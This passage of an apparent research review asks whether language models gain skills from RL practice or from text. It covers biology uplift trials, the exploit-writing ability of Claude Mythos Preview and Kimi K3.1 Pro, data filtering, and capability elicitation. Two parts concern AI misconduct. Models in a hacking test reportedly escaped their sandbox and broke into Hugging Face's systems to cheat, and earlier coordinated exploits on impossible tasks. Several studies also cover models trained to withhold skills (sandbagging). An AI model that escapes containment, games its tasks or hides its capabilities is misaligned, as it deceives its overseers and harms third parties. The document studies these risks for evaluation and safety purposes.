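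In a similar but smaller check, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got right only after RL. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper still allows that sustained training can add modest reasoning gains.

#### Evidence for new skills

Longer training is one of the main arguments on the other side. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged RL let a model solve puzzles that its predecessor failed even with many attempts. Yang found that when answers were limited to the length used in training, a later version's gain on physics came entirely from finishing within that limit, but physics is a different test from those puzzles.

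Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, ran what may be the most relevant experiment on learning from descriptions. Their prompt fully explained a new programming language based on an old Flash game, *Manufactoria*, in which robots carry strips of coloured tape. A program can remove the front colour from a tape, branch on that colour, and add a colour to the end. The prompt included one very simple program. The model had to write programs for harder tasks, such as accepting only tapes that contain green, green, red, blue, blue in that order.

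Qwen3-4B solved none of 100 such tasks in 128 attempts at each. RL with a pass-or-fail reward did not help, as the GRPO formula predicts. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, which led to occasional complete solutions. They then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 training steps the model still solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, but then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

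The original model failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was very likely below one in 4,000. The description included every rule, but the model needed practice and graded feedback to use them. On a harder group of tasks in the same language, however, the model never produced a complete solution, even with partial credit. Practising on related tasks first could replace the partial credit, but only if those tasks involved similar pattern matching.

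*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the long plateau. When the next level of problems is far too hard for the model, its few early successes are lucky guesses that teach it little. The model improves rapidly once correct solutions are common enough to reinforce.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, created all their model's pretraining data, so they could check directly what reinforcement learning (RL) added. The model learned to simplify strings of letters one rule at a time, for example by replacing "ae" with "c" and then "bc" with "a". During RL, it began to combine rules, replacing "bae" with "a" in one step. Before RL, the model solved only 17.5% of 80 test problems within 1,024 attempts and none of the hardest 32. After RL, it could reliably solve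 such problems within 16 attempts.

These problems were hard because the step-by-step solution didn't fit in the space allowed, so the original model might have solved some of them with more space. Still, the combined steps were valid procedures that didn't appear in its pretraining data. They resemble the productions in ACT-R that replace slow, step-by-step interpretation. RL also used failed attempts, which helped it suppress invalid shortcuts that were more common in failures. A version of the model trained only on its own successful solutions copied the invalid shortcuts in them.

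What the model practises also matters. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model individual operations on strings. After RL on pairs of operations, the model could carry out new pairs and longer chains, and the ability transferred to another task whose individual operations it already knew. Next-token training on the same data didn't have this effect, and neither did RL on single operations, according to the researchers' own summary.

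Results in mathematics are similar. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had practised two skills separately usually failed when a problem required both. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems with two linked parts and tested them on problems with three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary RL. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, so drilling each skill separately may be a poor use of training.

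Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, saw no new strategies emerge in their experiments. They taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, the model that knew both methods learned when to use each and scored at least 95%. Models that knew only one method levelled off at about 60% (forwards) and 50% (backwards), and never discovered the other.

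These findings conflict less than the debate suggests. In the experiments with the strongest evidence of new skills, the model already had the basic operations and RL taught it to combine them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' models apparently had no comparable way to get from one method to the other. RL therefore seems mainly to make existing behaviour more reliable, though it can build new procedures when the training tasks require them and some early attempts earn a reward. None of these studies tested RL on a frontier model, which developers train with RL on a much larger scale.

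### A robot that learns from its own attempts

Practice has brought clear gains in physical skills too. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced π\*0.6, a predecessor of the π0.7 model that cooked the sweet potato, and a training method called Recap. The robot first learns from demonstrations, then attempts the task on its own. People mark each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. Like DAgger's corrections, these show the robot what to do in situations its own errors created.

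A second network learns to predict how far the robot is from completing the task at each moment. If an action leaves the robot closer to success than the network predicted, the system labels the action "good". The robot's model trains on both good and bad actions, with the label in its prompt, so it can learn from failures. During use, the prompt always contains the "good" label so that the model doesn't imitate those failures.

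Physical Intelligence reported that Recap more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The tasks included making espresso, folding varied laundry and assembling cardboard boxes, and in one demonstration the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. Throughput depends on speed as well as success, so doubling it doesn't mean the success rate doubled. The company combined the robot's own attempts with human corrections, so practice alone may not account for the whole gain.

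### Improving without outside feedback

Human labels and reliable tests are expensive, so researchers have also tried using a model's own judgment as the reward. One approach has the model answer a question many times and rewards the answers that agree with the majority. Another rewards the model for being confident.

Both can work when the model's most common answer is correct. If it gives the correct answer 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 30%, rewarding its most common answer pushes it towards the correct one. But if it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and makes one mistake 45% of the time, the same training teaches it to make that mistake every time. Its answers become more consistent in both examples.

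*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that some of these gains depend little on the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained about 29 percentage points on a mathematics test with rewards for correct answers, about 27 with rewards for matching the model's most common answer and about 21 with random rewards. Because these random rewards contain no information about mathematics, training must have amplified habits the model already had. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Much of the evidence that RL adds nothing new also comes from Qwen models, so it may not apply equally to others.

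A model can also train on its own best guesses. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), choosing among 16 candidate continuations with a method like Karan and Du's added 12.4 points to an untrained model's score. Training the model to imitate this process achieved 11.6 of those points while generating just one answer. Applying the method again to the trained model added 1.6 more, which suggests that training had already captured most of the available gain.

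#### Thirty rewrites of a skill document

Self-improvement can also destroy knowledge that came from outside the model. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models repeatedly rewrite the expert-written skill documents from SkillsBench and two other tests, each time starting from the previous version. The models were told to find problems and improve the document, but saw no tasks, results or evaluations. Agents built on the same models then used the documents.

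On SkillsBench, the average pass rate fell from 40.2% with the original documents to 25.7% after thirty rewrites. About half of the drop came with the first rewrite. On a test of medical calculations, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% the models achieved with no document.

To find out what was lost, the researchers asked each model to write ten documents on each topic without seeing the expert's. They then split the expert's document into items, such as steps, paragraphs and blocks of code. After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten of the model's own documents had survived, but only 23.1% of those that appeared in none. The models mostly kept what they would have written anyway and discarded much of what only the expert knew. This helps explain why the documents that agents wrote for themselves in SkillsBench were so much less useful than the experts'.

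On SkillsBench, restoring the lost items that the model would not have written itself raised the pass rate from 25.7% to 34.5%, while restoring the other lost items raised it to 30.1%. In a separate experiment, the researchers left the expert's text unchanged but marked the unfamiliar items and told the agent to follow them closely. This raised the pass rate by an average of 4.8 percentage points, so agents had apparently been neglecting some of the most useful instructions.

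Rewriting a skill's description can help when results guide the changes. In *From Execution to Capability*, a model wrote procedures by comparing successful and failed runs of scientific programs, and the researchers kept a revision only if it helped on separate problems. The procedures raised a 27-billion-parameter model's success on complete problems by 6.3 points. The 9-billion-parameter model that had produced the runs stayed at 8.75% when given the procedures, so even a tested procedure may not help a model that can't yet turn it into working steps.

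## Written knowledge and dangerous skills in biology and hacking

Biologists and computer security researchers both publish detailed accounts of their work, so the training data of language models probably includes much of what either field has written down. Practice is much harder to get in biology. A model can run a program and, if it crashes, try again within seconds, while a person growing cells needs a laboratory and may wait days to learn that an attempt has failed. Governments and AI developers worry about both fields because a model might help untrained people make a dangerous virus or break into a computer network.

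### Novices in a biology laboratory

A language model can't use a pipette, so researchers usually measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with ordinary resources. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

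Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the leading ones of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some requests.

Participants attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that is not known to cause disease. The researchers told them what result to reach but gave them no protocol or technical training. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

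The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row represents four people with AI and five without, so it shows no clear difference. The AI group's advantage in growing cells was not quite statistically significant among all participants, but it was significant among those who attended regularly. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

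Hong and colleagues then divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. The models apparently helped people start tasks and get further into them, but the trial doesn't show that more people finished as a result. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore range from making success about a quarter less likely to more than doubling it.

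The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes about DNA assembly, where they had to analyse sequences and recommend materials. A novice who can't recognise a wrong answer can waste days following it. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

Both groups had written explanations, videos and weeks of practice, and both could learn from their failed attempts. The trial therefore measured how much a model's advice added to these, not what someone can do with only a description and no practice. It also tested people acting on a model's text, not the model's own skill. An experiment could fail because the model gave bad advice, because the person carried out good advice badly, or because the person never asked the right question.

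### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Biologists often attribute such failures to a lack of tacit knowledge, the knowledge people use in a skill but can't fully put into words. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell," made the idea famous.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. No group succeeded from published descriptions alone. The groups that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Some of the information the other groups lacked was easy to state, such as the maximum length of one electrical lead, but the people writing the descriptions had not realised that it mattered.

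Other tacit knowledge is physical or visual, such as how a pipette should feel in the hand or what healthy cells look like under a microscope. A demonstration can convey some of this better than text can. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The trial did not test videos separately, but these ratings fit the idea that novices needed to see the work done.

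The same trial suggests that tacit knowledge can be a weaker barrier than experts had assumed. The researchers expected growing cells to be difficult, because people traditionally learn sterile technique from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices managed it without a mentor or an AI model. Good equipment, videos and unlimited attempts seem to have been enough. Far fewer people completed DNA assembly and virus production. Assembly also depended on choosing the right materials from written information, so a lack of manual skill doesn't fully explain its low completion rate.

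Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a much smaller trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) asked ten novices to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, some with the help of a language model and some without. The AI users did slightly better, but with only ten participants the difference could easily be due to chance. Wrong answers from the model also delayed some participants.

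### Larger gains on a computer

Novices gained much more when the whole task took place on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people problems from eight sets of difficult biology questions and exercises. Most sets had multiple-choice or short answers, and two involved programming or longer problem-solving. Some participants worked for up to 13 hours on a single task.

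The researchers estimated that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The experts used the internet without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The two trials used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so newer technology doesn't explain the larger gain. The obvious difference is that a correct answer completed the computer task, while in the laboratory someone still had to carry it out. The participants and scoring also differed, so the ratio of 4.16 to 1.42 doesn't measure how much skill is lost in going from text to laboratory work.

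The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them did. Some novices must therefore have ignored good answers, asked poor questions or changed a correct answer to a wrong one. This makes it hard to infer a model's knowledge from a trial with people, or to predict what people will achieve from a model's test score.

The computer study also has weaknesses. Only ten people answered most of the question sets, each alternating between working with and without AI. A few found some of the questions posted online, although the researchers had asked them not to look at the answers. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

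### Small numbers, older models and expert users

The Active Site trial found no significant difference in completing the workflow, but it was too small to rule out an important effect. The researchers planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few people finishing in either group, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, and a tripling about 73% of the time.

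The models are also more than a year old, and current models are much stronger and may make fewer of the sequence errors that slowed the AI group. People may be learning to use them better too. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment could have helped a model diagnose the problem. However, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so heavier use might not help much.

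Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials in secret, and worked on separate tasks that they did not have to combine into a complete project.

Trained biologists might gain more than novices, because they can spot a wrong answer and put a good one into practice. In a 2024 study, OpenAI asked 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students to answer questions about planning a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

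Later evidence shows larger gains for experts, but only in written plans. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, PhD-level biologists planning a catastrophic biological scenario scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI models and 0.37 with the internet alone. Even the best plans had flaws that kept reviewers from judging them fully workable. No published laboratory trial seems to have measured the effect that matters most for safety, which is how much AI helps experienced biologists, or novices using models from late 2026.

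### Where Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

A model can attempt hacking without a person to carry out its instructions. To break into a system, an attacker needs a vulnerability (a flaw in the software) and an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to make the system do something its owner did not intend). In April 2026, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits.

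The improvement was especially large for exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found vulnerabilities in part of the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the test, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

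Anthropic had, however, deliberately trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for some security work. It assigned a small research team to improve the model's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities and to test for weaknesses in simulated systems. The company describes this as work for defenders. It doesn't say whether Mythos Preview's training used any of the same material, so "not explicitly trained" doesn't rule out practice on similar tasks.

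*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, noticed its model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as later training continued. The company had not set out to train this skill. It traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to practice on security tasks mixed in with the rest of the model's reinforcement learning (RL).

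Even coding practice with no security tasks would be close to practice at writing exploits. Fixing an ordinary bug means reading unfamiliar code, guessing why it fails, running it to check the guess, and revising the guess when the result is surprising. Writing an exploit involves much the same cycle with a different goal. In RL on coding tasks, automatic tests reward programs that work, so a model can practise this cycle many times. Carlini and colleagues also report that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

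Hacking is a poor example of a skill learned from text alone, because a model trained by writing and debugging programs has already practised most parts of it. Similarly, π0.7 had practised opening other things before it was asked to open an air fryer. Text still matters, since expert-written skill documents helped the SkillsBench agents with cybersecurity tasks.

Mythos Preview has also gone beyond published descriptions in at least one case. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a known browser vulnerability for which all public exploits worked only some of the time. The model built one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the benchmark, had privately discussed the same approach with another expert, but they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee found no public information about the technique. The model therefore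 could not have copied the procedure from a single text, though it could have combined ideas from many.

#### Finding a flaw and using it

Outside evidence also indicates that the advance was real but suggests it was uneven. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines results from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploits. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

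The improvement in finding vulnerabilities is less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 major organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just as some of them gained access to the model. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. A security company reported that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had publicised. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked tool, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

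Recognising a known type of flaw in code is closer to declarative knowledge, while building an exploit means carrying out a long procedure on a new case. Earlier models could often recognise such flaws but could rarely build exploits, although they had presumably read similar books and forum posts to later models. The distinction isn't clean, because models also run programs while searching for flaws. Still, we would expect this pattern if models first got the ideas from reading and later became able to use them through practice with code.

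### Cheap attempts with reliable checks

Software also gives clear feedback while a model is working. In Anthropic's tests, the model read a program's code, suggested a possible flaw, and ran the program to check. An automatic tool detected the memory errors that many of these flaws cause. Carlini and colleagues report that when an earlier model used this method on Firefox, all 112 bugs it submitted were real.

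With a check that good, a model doesn't need to succeed on every attempt. Anthropic ran about a thousand searches of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. One search found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and others found several dozen more problems. Each search cost about $20 on average, and the project could succeed even if almost all of them failed. By contrast, each Active Site participant had 156 hours of laboratory time, and only nine of the 153 completed the workflow.

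The benchmark results also show impressive ability but limited reliability. On one test of 41 browser vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview achieved the highest level of control on 21, counting the best of six attempts at each. No other model reached that level on any of them with the same software. On a larger test of 898 vulnerabilities, with some of the usual defences turned off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 (17.5%) within two hours, while Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. The test's creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of those vulnerabilities can be exploited in this way, so Mythos Preview succeeded on roughly a quarter of the possible cases.

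An attacker who has a copy of the software can make many attempts at an exploit in private and keep whichever works. A failed attempt against a real target, however, can alert the defenders, and there may be no second chance. Reliability therefore matters more in the final attack than in the preparation, so an exploit that works almost every time is worth much more than one that works occasionally.

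Models can get feedback in biology too, if people run the experiments for them. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had improved a standard laboratory procedure by proposing changes, receiving the results from scientists and proposing more. Each round still took laboratory time. Automated laboratories could shorten each round, which would make practising biology more like practising software.

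### Removing the hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

If a dangerous skill depends on text, removing that text from a model's training should weaken the skill. Moonshot tried this before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It planned to publish the model's weights, which would let anyone run or modify the model. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding.

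The company then compared this model with a version trained with the security material left in. Each had three attempts to exploit recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as Linux, with the usual defences turned on. Maier reports scores of 90.5% with the security material and 81.0% without it.

The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the scores would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 54% and 43%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are rough, but they suggest the removal made the model somewhat less reliable without taking the skill away.

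The previous model, Kimi K3, scored only 33% on the same test, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including RL across hundreds of subject areas. So 48 points of the improvement came without the security material, and restoring that material added 9.5 more. This is strong evidence that general practice can build hacking skill.

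Moonshot removed security practice along with security text, so the 9.5-point drop doesn't show how much the text alone contributes. Kimi K3.1 Pro also started from a pretrained model, and the pretraining data probably included a great deal about security, so the removal may have come too late to take much knowledge away. The scores come from Moonshot's own test, and Moonshot apparently trained only one version of the model with the security material and one without it.

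An outside evaluation confirms that the released model is still good at hacking. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on three new simulated networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, although neither completed the hardest network.

### Models that never read the biology

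In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) tested removing knowledge of biological threats much earlier, before training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data from which automatic filters had removed text related to such threats. The filtered models did far worse than an ordinary one on questions about that material, with no measurable loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

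The gap was also hard to close with further training. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. This is apparently because the filtered models had to learn the subject almost from the beginning, whereas training can quickly restore knowledge that was only suppressed.

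Filtering seems to have had a larger effect here than in Moonshot's model. One likely reason is that O'Brien and colleagues filtered the text before training. Another is that they tested knowledge of facts. A model can't work out the result of a biology experiment from general skill in biology, but it can rediscover how a program fails by running it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the *Deep Ignorance* models were also tiny by current standards, and a frontier model might infer more of the missing material from the ordinary science that remains.

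Filtering gave much weaker protection when O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, because the filtered models could then use it to answer questions they had otherwise failed. A search tool or a downloaded document could therefore restore much of the missing knowledge. These were still written questions, and a person who wanted to use the answers in a laboratory would need the same slow practice as the Active Site novices. An agent that looked up a missing hacking technique, however, could start testing it at once.

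## Whether testers can bring out a dangerous capability that was never practised

Elicitation is the prompting, tooling or training that testers use to get the best performance they can from a model. When a model's training data has been filtered, as in *Deep Ignorance*, a tester's conclusions about the model depend on whether the tester supplies the missing text.

A tester may want to know whether enough effort can bring out a dangerous skill, whether the model would use the skill without being asked, or whether it would succeed at its first real attempt. The answers can differ for the same model. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, someone who keeps trying to misuse it can probably get it to succeed, but its first attempt will very likely fail. The success rate doesn't show whether the model would try without being asked.

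Some models have used hacking skills in ways nobody requested. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models taking an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, for information that would help them cheat. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had coordinated exploits some weeks earlier to cheat on tasks that were accidentally impossible, although nobody had told them to hack anything. Ordering a model to hack and scoring the result would not have measured this tendency to hack without being told to.

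### Why failure gives only a lower bound

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to typical versions of a task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the skill itself, so testers can ask a model to answer as a professional translator but can't give it a French–English dictionary.

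By this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because there may be a better prompt that nobody has tried. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task, the tester can be about 95% confident that its success rate is below 3%, since 0.97^100 is about 0.05, but only for the prompt, tools and time limit used in the test. In the experiment with invented countries, a model scored zero on a capital city in one format but completed the same fact correctly in another. The best score anyone has reached is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do.

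### What each method adds

Prompting a model doesn't train it, but the model may refuse to show a skill it has. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that this is convenient because the same model can be used for many tests. As long as the training rewards only willingness to comply, it reveals a skill without teaching it.

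Testers can give a model documents, which add facts and methods, and tools, which add operations that someone else has programmed. The model may then succeed without having known a procedure that the document spells out, or without being able to perform a hard step that the tool performs for it. This may not matter for judging the risk of misuse, because someone planning misuse could often download the same document or tool.

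Repeated attempts teach the model nothing if each one starts afresh, though someone has to recognise and pick out the successes. If the model sees why its earlier attempts failed, it is practising. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use the term "accessible support" for the behaviours a model can produce within a realistic budget of attempts and computing power. The definition includes a budget because a language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability, including a working exploit for any program. An answer that appears once in a thousand attempts is accessible to a tester who can make several thousand, but not to one who can make only ten.

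A few demonstrations show the model what success looks like. If one demonstration is enough for a long and varied task, the model very probably had most of the skill already. Supervised fine-tuning on hundreds or thousands of demonstrations can teach the model a skill it lacked. Bad demonstrations can hide a skill. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained capable models on answers from a weaker one, Llama 7B, the models did better than it but often remained far below their own best. This is a problem for testing skills that no available person or model can demonstrate well.

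Reinforcement learning (RL) adds practice and feedback. It can build procedures that nobody has demonstrated, but it can also just make an existing behaviour more common. Li and Liu show how large that second effect can be. Suppose a model can give answer a or answer b, with probabilities p before training and q after it, and rewards R. If training reaches its theoretical optimum,

ln(q_a / q_b) = ln(p_a / p_b) + (R_a − R_b)/β,

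where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. Say that a is correct, earns one more point of reward than b, and starts out a thousand times less likely. With β at 0.2, a ends up about a seventh as common as b. With β at 0.1, it ends up 22 times as common. The model could already produce the answer in both cases, so a sudden jump in its score would not mean that it had learned something new.

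Li and Liu conclude that a method's name doesn't show whether it revealed a skill or taught one. Demonstrations can contain behaviour the model could never have produced, and RL may only amplify behaviour that was already there. This seems right, but where they draw the line between revealing and teaching depends on the tester's budget, so two testers with different resources could classify the same result differently.

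### Recovering skills that researchers had locked

To test which methods could recover a hidden skill, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the skill without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information.

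Demonstrations from one area often unlocked skills in others, even when the researchers had used a different password for each area. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers also recovered most of the coding skill. It worked less well in mathematics because the locked model imitated the weak model, which was very bad at mathematics, and so rarely produced a correct answer for training to reward.

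Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study by AISI with FAR.AI and Anthropic, tried single demonstrations on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Two versions of the model withheld skills, and training each on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the missing performance. The testers kept whichever stage of training gave the highest test score, which probably makes the method look a little better than it is.

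The same training also raised the scores of some models that were withholding nothing, by about 10 percentage points. One of the withholding models gained about 35 points on hacking exercises, although giving it the password had added only 13, so the demonstration did more than restore the skill it was withholding. At noughts and crosses, a single demonstration took most models to nearly 100%. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen, which takes no hidden skill and little new skill.

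*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that easily recovering a skill from a locked model may show only that the lock was weak. A bigger difficulty for skills known only from text is that the locked models had already practised, because the researchers had trained them to perform well when given the password. These experiments therefore show how easily a tester can recover a practised skill, but not how hard it would be to bring out one that the model has only read about.

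The stage of training at which a model learns to withhold a skill also matters. Greenblatt and colleagues trained some very small models from scratch with the password lock in place, and unlocking them took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had acquired the lock later. The amount was still small, but the task was a toy one, applying short sequences of simple functions to four digits.

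### Measuring how much training it took

Testers could use the amount of added training to judge whether it taught a model a skill or brought out one the model mostly had already. The more training it takes, the more likely it is that the training taught the skill. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper, reports that eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform equally well in arithmetic, science questions and several other kinds of task. Sometimes a few bits in a single example were enough to elicit the skill.

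One way to measure how much training it takes to bring out a capability is to count the parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, that training has to change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that changing 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands, still a tiny share of a model with billions.

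In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure prompts, training data and changed weights on one scale. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen score. The program must include any prompt, examples or new weights it needs. A 4,358-bit program, about the size of 90 words of plain text, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on school mathematics problems. None of the three models they tested had scored above 29.6% without help.

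Higher scores can require far more bits. The smallest of the three models, SmolLM3, kept improving on the same problems until the program reached about six gigabytes. The number of bits needed for occasional success may therefore be a poor guide to the number needed for reliability. All these lengths are upper limits, because nobody can compute the shortest possible program and a cleverer tester might find a shorter one.

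A third measure counts only what the model learns that carries over to new cases. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define it as

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L),

where ℓᵢ is the model's error on training example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average error on new examples. Suppose the errors on four examples are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the finished model averages 0.5. The total is 2.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0, or 3 bits. Memorising random answers scores about zero on average, because it doesn't help with new cases.

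Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the training method as well as the model. Learning the required answer format can be mistaken for acquiring the skill. A single well-chosen example can also remove ten bits of uncertainty, if it shows which of 1,024 equally likely rules is correct.

This last point makes a low count hard to interpret. In Harry Collins's laser study, a laboratory could fail because it didn't know the length limit on one electrical lead, a fact that takes only a few bits to write down. A small amount of training could therefore have supplied a crucial missing fact to a model that lacked the capability. For someone assessing danger, though, a low count is bad news whether or not the model already had the capability, because the last step takes so little training. A high count is reassuring only about people who lack the resources for the training.

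### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous assessment of such a release should include the ways a malicious person could modify the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before its release. They imagined an attacker with expertise in reinforcement learning and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

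For biology, they used RL to train gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, search the web and answer specialist questions. They also had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into published laboratory procedures, and trained gpt-oss to find them. The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The modified version scored above an approximate expert baseline of 20%, but it did worse than experts at finding errors in procedures, despite being trained for that task.

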